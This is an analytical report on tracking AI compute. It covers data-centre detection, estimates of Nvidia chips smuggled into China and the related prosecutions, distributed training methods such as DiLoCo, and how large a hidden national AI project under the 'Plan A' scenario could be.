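Thermal images can show that equipment is running, as those from campaigners' flights over the Memphis turbines did, but they don't identify the business either. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a satellite picture of heat escaping from a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The town's largest mine uses 700 MW, more than most AI sites in Epoch's survey.

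A site that generates its own power may not appear in a utility's records. A search of customers' bills in May 2026 would have missed Colossus 2, which had no grid power then, but its gas turbines were easy to see from the air. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using electricity records alongside images, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw a suspicious amount of power. But a foreign government searching for a secret project could not count on the local utility's help.

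### Tenants and workloads

A complete map of data centres still wouldn't show who uses them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rental arrangements for particular sites are often secret. Epoch can name OpenAI as the user of Abilene because the companies have said so, but it lists Google DeepMind only as a "speculative" user of Omaha and Alibaba as a "likely" user of Zhangbei. Its ownership figures don't show who the users are either, because they assign rented chips to the cloud company.

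The work a data centre does is harder still to identify. Images taken during construction may show where the rows of servers will go, but once the site opens, an observer sees little more than staff cars. A training run's heavy data traffic passes between chips inside the site. The traffic that crosses the public internet, such as downloads of data or software, is modest and irregular, and may look like any other business traffic.

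A training run the size of GPT-4's would take up about 1% of Abilene for 100 days. The other 99% could go on serving customers, and the site would look the same from above. Useful evidence of a project that size would have to come from the operator's records, inspectors or someone who worked on it.

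## Nvidia chips smuggled into China

Satellite images can show a data centre, but not how its owner obtained the chips. American export controls have tested whether anyone can track AI chips after their first sale. The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022, yet Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into the country by the end of 2025. That is more than twice the computing power of Colossus 1. Most of the evidence comes from a few criminal cases and newspaper investigations.

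### Export rules since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it widened the restrictions. China could still buy Nvidia's weaker H20, and imported nearly $18 billion worth before Commerce began requiring a licence for that chip too, in April 2025. The US lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. By April 2026 the American rules were looser again, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that enforces export controls, tightened them with a new rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States.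 The Bureau chose these countries because it sees a high risk of diversion, in which buyers pass the chips on to someone the rules exclude. The rule also covers data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries.

### How Epoch reached 660,000

Epoch estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s have been smuggled into China (90% interval). The median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied more than half of China's total. The estimate covers only chips physically in China, so it leaves out any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

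Epoch estimated smuggling in two ways, from reports of diverted chips and from the resale market in China. The two estimates should roughly agree, because a smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a Chinese buyer.

For the first estimate, Epoch listed indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 that allege chips went missing or went to China. The 12 cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch rounds to almost 300,000. Two companies, the server maker Supermicro and the cloud provider Megaspeed, account for nine-tenths of the computing power. If investigators had missed those two, the total would have been about 30,000 H100-equivalents.

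To account for unreported diversion, Epoch assumes that between 10% and 80% of all diversion has come to light, with a median of about 25%, although a footnote gives the range as 10% to 60%. Nobody has measured this detection rate for chips. Epoch draws on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate for chips than for some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

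| Assumed detection rate | 300,000 alleged, divided by the rate | 150,000 after discounts, divided by the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.2 million | 600,000 |
| 80% | 375,000 | 190,000 |

The middle column overstates smuggling, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. Epoch's model includes between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the chips missing from Megaspeed. It then reduces the result by about a fifth to account for inaccurate reporting. The last column uses the middle of each range, which lowers the alleged total to roughly 150,000.

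Epoch's simulation draws values from the full ranges instead of using their midpoints. It gives a median of 530,000 for this route, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the rough calculation produces almost the same spread, so most of the uncertainty comes from that rate, which Epoch had to borrow from other kinds of crime.

The second estimate starts with the number of sellers in China. Selling these chips is legal there, and sellers need to attract customers, so reporters can find some of them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers that year, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, or 120,000 chips in all. A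 few very large sellers could raise the total considerably.

Epoch allows for even larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the H20 restrictions increased demand. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of chips reached China in those months, almost $400 million of it through one dealer. Epoch adds chips that buyers obtained without a dealer, which it estimates at about 18% of the total. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

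Epoch combines the two estimates by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the first. The combined interval starts at 290,000, higher than the bottom of either interval alone. This narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely unrelated. Five cases appear in both lists, and both estimates rely on some of the same newspaper investigations, so the combined interval is probably too narrow.

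### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023, before most of the press reports, Grunewald and Fist had estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if there was a concerted effort to do so.

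Grunewald and Fist used reports from six news outlets and their own search of three Chinese online marketplaces. They found 132 listings for restricted chips, and the sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. They describe these data as patchy and probably unreliable. A seller can list chips it does not have, and two sellers can list the same chips.

Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares the three estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets:

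| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Total through 2025 | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates differ less in number of chips than in H100-equivalents. Epoch's total of 466,000 chips is 23% above the 378,000 it gets by combining the other two estimates, but its total in H100-equivalents is 47% above ChinaTalk's. Epoch assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are more than twice as fast as H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s.

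The three estimates are close partly because they are related. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed CNAS's range for sales per dealer and received comments from the analysts behind both earlier estimates. Their agreement therefore adds little to the evidence from the underlying cases.

### Supermicro

In March 2026, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Supermicro, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. They are Wally Liaw, a co-founder; Steven Chang, a manager at its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The indictment alleges that they sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian company that sent many of them on to China.

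Epoch estimates that the $2.5 billion corresponds to about 80,000 chips. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that the buyer provided one in every 20 dollars that Supermicro earned in 2024 and 2025. Supermicro's accounts showed that its sales were large, but not that a customer was passing the servers on.

Prosecutors are much more specific about a smaller amount, $510 million worth of servers that they say went to China in April and May 2025. They also say in the indictment that most of the servers the buyer ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, but they give no figure. Epoch therefore counts between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion in its model.

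The public learned of the sales about two years after they began in 2024. Officials knew earlier, since the Bureau of Industry and Security had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the buyer long before the indictment. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes evidence that prosecutors later cited, including a recording from the eve of a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025.

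An earlier in-person inspection had failed to expose the alleged diversion. In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, but prosecutors allege that the real equipment had already gone to China. At eight chips per server, a common number, that many servers would hold about 17,000 chips.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, Sun had pleaded guilty by October 2026. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Prosecutors say Chang is in Taiwan and still at large. The amounts have not been tested at trial.

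Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Supermicro says the alleged conduct broke its policies, and that it put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with the contractor. Nvidia calls strict compliance a top priority and says it does not service diverted systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026). The article adds that rule changes might by then have allowed licensed exports of some of the same servers.

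The number of servers in a smuggling case can be larger than the number that reached China. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. Counting all 130 would overstate the alleged number by 76%.

### Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 are the second-largest entry in Epoch's list, but the gap between the two counts does not establish where the missing chips went.

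The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) dates the start of the investigation to 2024, when Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

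Newspapers had reported suspicions about Megaspeed by October 2025, but the two departments did not publicly set out this history until 17 November 2026, after a week of intense press attention. In their statement, they announced no charges and referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable laws, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

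Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings.

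On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell to them, which the government will normally refuse. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or could become involved in diversion. Commerce can act on that risk without proving that any chip reached China.

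Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, says the listing will have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and the listing lacks a provision that would extend it to more foreign-made goods. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If so, the listing matters because it means the US will normally refuse licence applications.

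### The Xinjiang sites and the missing locations

Bloomberg reported in 2025 on planning documents for data centres in Xinjiang, in western China, where developers expected to install 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. If all were H100s, they would equal about a sixth of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

Unlike the sales evidence, the documents gave investigators places to look. But they recorded only what developers hoped to obtain, and a developer can get approval for a building before it has any chips. 115,000 H100s would need about 160 MW at 1.4 kilowatts each, but a site with enough cooling for that might hold Chinese chips instead.

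The public does not know where most of the estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents are. Epoch can estimate the total to within a factor of about five, mainly from cases that became public a year or more after the alleged trade began. A government can learn from such an estimate that Chinese companies have far more computing power than legal sales would suggest, but not which buildings to inspect.

Many buyers may also have sites too small to stand out. One vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 300 H100s need only about 0.4 MW. One broker arranged an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, which would need about 3.4 MW. That is still well below the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect outsiders to find most sites.

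The 2,400 H100s in that one order could still deliver about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization, roughly two and a half times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch lists all 2,400 chips as diverted.

### Enforcement and location checks

US enforcement has increased. The Department of Justice counts 17 people charged in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. The increase could reflect more smuggling, better detection, or both, but only better detection would justify raising Epoch's 25%.

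Grunewald and Fist reported in June 2025 that the Bureau of Industry and Security had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. The bureau also cannot investigate freely inside China, where the chips end up. Its total budget was $191 million, and the White House had asked for $313 million for 2026. Both figures are well below the $2.5 billion in sales alleged in the Supermicro case.

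Chip companies are better placed to collect information but have limited reasons to do so. Exporters face criminal penalties only if they break the rules willfully. Grunewald and Fist say this encourages exporters to check no more than the law requires. They propose that exporters notify the Bureau whenever a controlled chip crosses a border or changes owner. A register of these notices would help officials spot missing chips sooner, if the notices were truthful.

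Their other main technical proposal is to verify where chips are. In one design, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded message, the chip returns it with a digital signature, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 500 kilometres. A slow reply is weaker evidence of the chip's location, because network delays can make a nearby chip seem far away.

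Grunewald and Fist suggest requiring, as a condition of import, regular proof that a chip is outside China. If a chip stopped replying, officials would know which one to ask about and who had bought it, long before a newspaper or court case revealed that it was missing. They might not know where it had gone. Chips sold without the feature could not be checked this way unless Nvidia could add it through software.

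Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, reports that American lawmakers have proposed requiring location tracking in advanced chips. Industry leaders doubt that it would stop the trade entirely. Tracking could still improve estimates of smuggling, because a count of chips that fail the location check would replace some of the guesswork about how much smuggling is detected.

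Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without moving them into China. Senator Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The remote-access part of the November 2026 rule addresses this. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives its threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

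Operators already providing that much computing power to the companies covered by the rule have 90 days to get a licence. They and their suppliers must also check who owns and controls their customers.

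## Training one model across many sites

A few hundred chips in an ordinary building matter little at the frontier unless many such buildings can be used to train the same model. Large training runs have usually needed one big site, which is a main reason to expect a frontier project to show up in satellite images. Since 2023, researchers have developed ways to spread a run over distant sites while sending far less data between them.

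### Why the chips usually sit together

In ordinary training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and split each batch of text. Each group uses its share to calculate a gradient, which shows how every parameter should change. The groups average their gradients, update the parameters and start the next batch. A group cannot start early, because its copy of the model would then differ from the others.

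The gradient contains one number per parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters, such as Chinchilla, that is 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, and the groups exchange it at every step. A business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) would take almost two minutes to send it, but a step should take seconds. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that such a connection could send the gradient of a model with at most 560 million parameters in under a second.

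Developers also split single layers of a large network among several chips, which must then exchange results within each training step. All this favours short, fast cables inside one site. It also means that one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others.

### Many local steps, then one shared update

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", lets each group train alone for a while. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a cycle of five steps:

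1. Every group receives the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each group trains its copy for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from those it started with.
4. The groups average these differences and use the average to update the shared model.
5. Every group receives the updated model, and the cycle starts again.

With M groups, the shared update is

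Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m), θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ),

where θ_old is the shared model, θ_m is group m's model after its H steps, and OuterOpt is the rule for applying the update. If the rule simply subtracted Δ, the new model would be the plain average of the groups' models. Douillard and colleagues got better results with momentum, which also carries each update some way in the direction of earlier ones.

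The models tested had 60 million to 400 million parameters. In the main experiment, eight groups trained a 150-million-parameter model and shared an update every 500 steps. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same time and compute. The groups communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training. Sharing updates even less often had a small effect, as perplexity was 2.9% higher when the groups shared every 1,000 steps instead of every 50.

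### Sending less data and waiting less

DiLoCo still sends the whole model at each update, so the groups briefly need a fast connection and sit idle until the transfer finishes. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the groups share the model a few layers at a time, keep training while the data is on its way, and compress the numbers they send to 4 bits each.

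The largest model in these experiments had 4 billion parameters. In a longer test, two groups trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes between the groups, while the streaming version exchanged 11, about 400 times less. Both finished with a loss of 2.45. Over a 1 Gbps link, ordinary training would take about 46 days and the streaming version about 9 hours.

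A simulation suggests that chips training a 100-billion-parameter model with the streaming version could spend 95% of their time computing with a link of 1 to 5 Gbps, while ordinary training would need about 300 Gbps. The streaming version needs little more bandwidth as the model grows, because each training step also takes longer, which leaves more time to send data.

Adding groups makes the model worse, but less so at larger sizes. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared the final loss for the original form of DiLoCo:

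| Parameters | Ordinary training | Two groups | Four groups | Eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.096 | Not reported |

Even differences in loss this small can take a lot of compute to make up. Under the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, closing the 1.1% gap for eight groups at 2.4 billion parameters would take about 25% more compute, and closing the gap for four groups at 10 billion parameters would take about 6% more.

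The next version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), lets groups train at different speeds. A central program collects parts of the model from whichever groups are ready and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A 5-billion-parameter model trained by eight groups on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training. With 16 groups, a smaller model did slightly worse.

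Other researchers have had more trouble. The same paper acknowledges a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues in which a version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports two runs that tried to reproduce one part of the streaming method, training while data is in transit, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Both became unstable and failed, one after about 900 steps and the other after about 500. The runs left out layer-by-layer sharing, which the researchers concluded was crucial for stability. The method can work well, but a developer outside Google may need a good deal of trial and error to get the same results.

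### Runs so far

Prime Intellect, a company, scaled the method to 10 billion parameters with INTELLECT-1 in 2024. In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that Google had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, more than 20 times faster than it could have with conventional methods. The largest such run by parameter count known by late 2026 appears to be Covenant-72B, which participants trained over the internet.

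Frontier developers have split much larger runs, but over shorter distances and with ordinary training. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, probably two to four. In May 2025, Nvidia tested ordinary training of a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

The table assumes a trillion training tokens for INTELLECT-1 and 20 tokens per parameter for Covenant-72B and Google's 12-billion-parameter model. The Gemini figure is Epoch's estimate.

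| Run | Sites | Approximate compute | Share of Grok 4's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | Nearby buildings | 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | A tenth to all of it |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 1/800 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 1/8,000 |
| Google's 12B model | Four US regions | 2 × 10²² FLOP | 1/29,000 |

The Covenant-72B run showed that strangers' computers can train a fairly large model together, but about 180 H100-equivalents in one server room could have done the same computation in 100 days.

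China claims that a network joining data centres in 40 cities can work almost as efficiently as a single site. Google's run across four regions makes part of this believable, because it shows that distant sites can train together without long waits. But "efficiency" may mean only that the chips were busy, which would not show how large the run was or how good the model was. The network also may not have used all 40 cities for one run. The claim would be much stronger if outsiders could examine the model and compare it with one trained at a single site.

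### Epoch's 10-gigawatt design

In 2025, Epoch studied whether a company could do a much larger training run by using spare power wherever it exists. The design places data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and connects them with a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre. Together, the data centres would draw 10 GW and hold about 3.7 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At 30% utilization, the chips would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, 100 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

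Epoch AI's design uses ordinary training, in which the sites share an update after every step, so it does not depend on DiLoCo. Each network link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, with about $290 million for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. Constructing the data centres would cost about $90 billion, and the servers another $150 billion.

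The example run trains a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens, nearly seven times Epoch's estimate of the usable stock of human-written text. Epoch chose this example as a hard case for the network. It expects that in practice much of the compute would go to reinforcement learning and generating data, which are easier to spread across sites because the sites can work more independently.

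The power supply is less certain. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would be ready to provide so much capacity, and uses them to indicate what the surrounding areas could supply. It also cites an estimate that the American grid could serve 76 GW of new data centres if the data centres cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. However, a company would need permits in several states, and each extra link between sites could fail. Epoch therefore expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power, and to spread training across sites mainly for runs above 10 GW.

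### The limit that delay sets

Training steps happen one after another, so in a run of fixed length, more steps leave less time for each. Developers can take fewer steps by processing more text in each one, but beyond the "critical batch size", the average gradient is already accurate and more text barely improves it. Epoch extrapolates from published experiments and estimates this size at 1.1 billion tokens for the example run. At that size, the run's 2,000 trillion tokens take about 1.8 million steps, and finishing in 100 days leaves 4.8 seconds per step.

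A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. Sending the gradient at 6 petabits per second takes about 190 milliseconds more. The total is under 5% of the step, so even if the chips were idle for all of that time, the run would take at most 105 days.

Distance adds little time to the training run. A ring of 40,000 kilometres, enough to circle the Earth, would delay each step by 0.2 seconds, or about four days over the whole run. Most of the difficulty is in sending so much data quickly.

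Delay becomes more important as runs grow. The critical batch size rises roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, so the number of steps does too. With 100 times as many tokens, a run of the same duration would need ten times as many steps and have only 0.48 seconds for each. The delay on the 4,800-kilometre ring would then take up 5% of every step, and on the ring around the Earth more than 40%. DiLoCo eases this limit by having the groups wait for one another less often, but their copies of the model drift apart between updates. The same limit applies within a single building, but over much shorter distances.

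### What dispersal does to visibility

Splitting a run across 23 sites the size of those in Epoch AI's design would not hide it. The smallest site would draw about 300 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect outsiders to find most data centres above 10 MW. Limiting each site to 10 MW would mean spreading a 10 GW run across 1,000 sites. Epoch AI says using so many sites would require a different kind of network and bring little benefit, except perhaps concealment.

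The case is less clear for a run the size of Grok 4's. Finishing it in 100 days would take about 15 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, each near the detection limit. If an observer had an independent 10% chance of finding each site, the chance of finding at least one would be 79%. At 2% per site, it would be 26%. The chances probably wouldn't be independent, because a method that misses one site may miss similar ones, while a shared builder or supplier could lead investigators from one site to the next. Finding one site would reveal only a fifteenth of the computing power.

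The project would still have to buy about 145,000 H100-equivalents for its 15 sites, more than Colossus 1 had when it opened. At Colossus 1's cost per chip, they would cost nearly $8 billion. The project would need even more chips if training across sites were less efficient. It would also deal with more landlords, utilities and contractors, and employ technicians at every site, so more people could notice or report something. Records of chip sales and reports from staff therefore become more important as sites get smaller. The network links between sites are a less dependable clue. New fibre across several states would attract attention, but Google's 12-billion-parameter run needed only the kind of capacity that already exists between data centres.

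Spreading training across many sites may do more to protect a project from sabotage than from discovery. In Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo, training continued after whole groups of chips dropped out, and the groups rejoined later. A state that disabled one of 15 equal sites might slow such a run by only 7%. That is a problem for the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, because the saboteur would have to find and disable most of the sites.

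### One run over several cloud accounts

A developer can also disperse a run by renting computing power from several sources. Seferis and Fist (2026) conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably recognise one training run split over several accounts or companies, largely from usage records the providers already keep. Splitting a run does not reduce the computing it needs, and the parts still have to exchange data. The checks would also flag some innocent customers, which Seferis and Fist consider acceptable because few companies can afford frontier training.

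Seferis and Fist did not test their approach on real workloads. They assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training, and that these providers verify their customers and report large jobs to one another or to a regulator. That might require the United States, the European Union and China to cooperate. They also take some reassurance from the small size of earlier dispersed runs, citing experiments with up to a billion parameters, but Covenant-72B has since weakened that argument. They acknowledge that their approach could fail if future methods needed almost no communication. Cloud records would also not cover a developer that trains on its own chips.

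## A secret national AI project, and estimates of how large it could be

Cloud records would not reveal a model that a government trained secretly on its own chips. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has tried to estimate how many chips a government could hide from its rivals. The estimate supports *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and each worries that the other is cheating.

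### The agreement in Plan A

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no agreement. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction of what governments will do.

Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) how the agreement could work between governments that do not trust each other. The governments would take control of new chips at the few companies that design and make them. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and the governments would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. All the chips would then go to data centres that the other country can audit. The monitoring equipment for these data centres would take another year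 or two to develop.

Companies keep training better models, but only up to a limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, development pauses when models are about as capable as the most gifted people, while researchers work out how to make more capable systems safe. A secret project could ignore the limit, so the agreement depends on keeping any such project too small to get far ahead.

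### From a share to a number of chips

The scenario's supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both China's diversion and US enforcement are competent. It estimates that China's covert project could hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power when the agreement begins (80% interval) without the US getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group then uses a model of AI progress to estimate how fast a project of that size would advance.

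The word "unambiguous" is important because American officials might strongly suspect a project well inside this range but be unable to prove anything. The range also relies heavily on judgement. Members of the group had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and say they remain substantially uncertain.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. That is a reasonable extrapolation, since the 15 million that existed in January 2026 would become about 230 million in three years if the total grew 2.5 times a year. The table converts the shares into numbers of chips and shows how much training those chips could do in 100 days at 40% utilization.

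| Share of world compute | H100-equivalents | Training in 100 days | Known quantity of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, low end | 200,000 | 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Colossus 1 in February 2025 |
| 0.25%, assumed in the scenario | 500,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Half of OpenAI's Abilene site |
| 0.75%, median when published | 1.5 million | 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | A third more than Colossus 2 |
| 1.4%, high end | 2.8 million | 9.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | A tenth of Berg and Ho's open national project |

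Even the smallest of these projects could do a larger training run than Grok 4's, the largest with a public estimate, though runs that large might be unremarkable by 2029. Berg and Ho estimate an openly run American project at 27 million H100-equivalents, 54 times the 500,000 that the scenario assumes for the covert project.

The scenario's figure is also a third of the supplement's median of 1.5 million, which doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the project after it starts. Alexander's account uses a larger number. He reports that the group expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 3 million H100-equivalents untraced, slightly above the top of the interval.

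Smuggling estimates provide a rough check on these numbers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, already more than the scenario assumes for the covert project. That was about 4.4% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026, a share roughly three times the top of the Plan A interval. The same 660,000 would be only 0.33% of the 2029 total. If smuggled chips still made up 4.4% of the total in 2029, China would have 8.8 million smuggled H100-equivalents.

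Epoch's estimate counts chips that left the legal trade, including many that Chinese companies may use openly and some that American investigators have evidence about. The Plan A estimate counts only chips that would stay out of the declared data centres without the US getting proof. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast interview, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued that about 99% of AI compute is in large sites that governments could declare, and that smuggled chips could not keep pace. But export controls have so far been enforced much less effectively than the supplement assumes. If enforcement stayed that weak until the agreement began, the top of the range, 1.4%, could be too low.

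Larger projects are harder to hide because they use more electricity. 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 425 MW for the computers alone if they used as much power per unit of computing as Colossus 2. They would need about 130 MW at the ratio Epoch projects for a Google building due in 2028. Both figures are far above the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect outsiders to find most data centres.

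### Why a small project would fall behind

The AI Futures Project expects the covert project to advance slowly because compute drives progress and the project would have little of it. About 100 million of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, 200 times as many as a covert project with 500,000 would have.

How much this slows the project depends on how useful extra compute is. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay by Tom Davidson for the research organization Forethought, quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate for an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Ten times as much compute makes it go about five times as fast. Applied in reverse, this means that a project with P H100-equivalents would be slower than the rest of the world by a factor of

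5^log₁₀(100 million / P).

For 500,000 H100-equivalents the factor is about 40, with about 77 at the low end of the interval and 12 at the high end. If the rest of the world could go through an intelligence explosion in one year, the hidden project would need between 12 and 77 years on its own. Alexander says the group calculates that a hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage, which fits the faster end of this range.

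The calculation favors the open side, because no single company would have all of the world's research compute. The project with 500,000 would be only about eight times slower than a company with a tenth of the world's total. The calculation also assumes that the hidden project learns nothing from anyone else.

The gap in compute between a secret project and the rest of the world would keep widening. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so a hidden stock that stayed the same size would shrink to a ten-thousandth of its original share. The plan lets computing power grow while holding back new methods because a secret project can copy methods but not chips.

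### Borrowed methods

Plan A requires companies to publish their new methods, and regulators decide which ones are too dangerous to use. Forethought's essay points out that a country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned methods almost immediately. The slowdown factors above would then be much too large, because the hidden project would need compute only to apply the methods, not to discover them.

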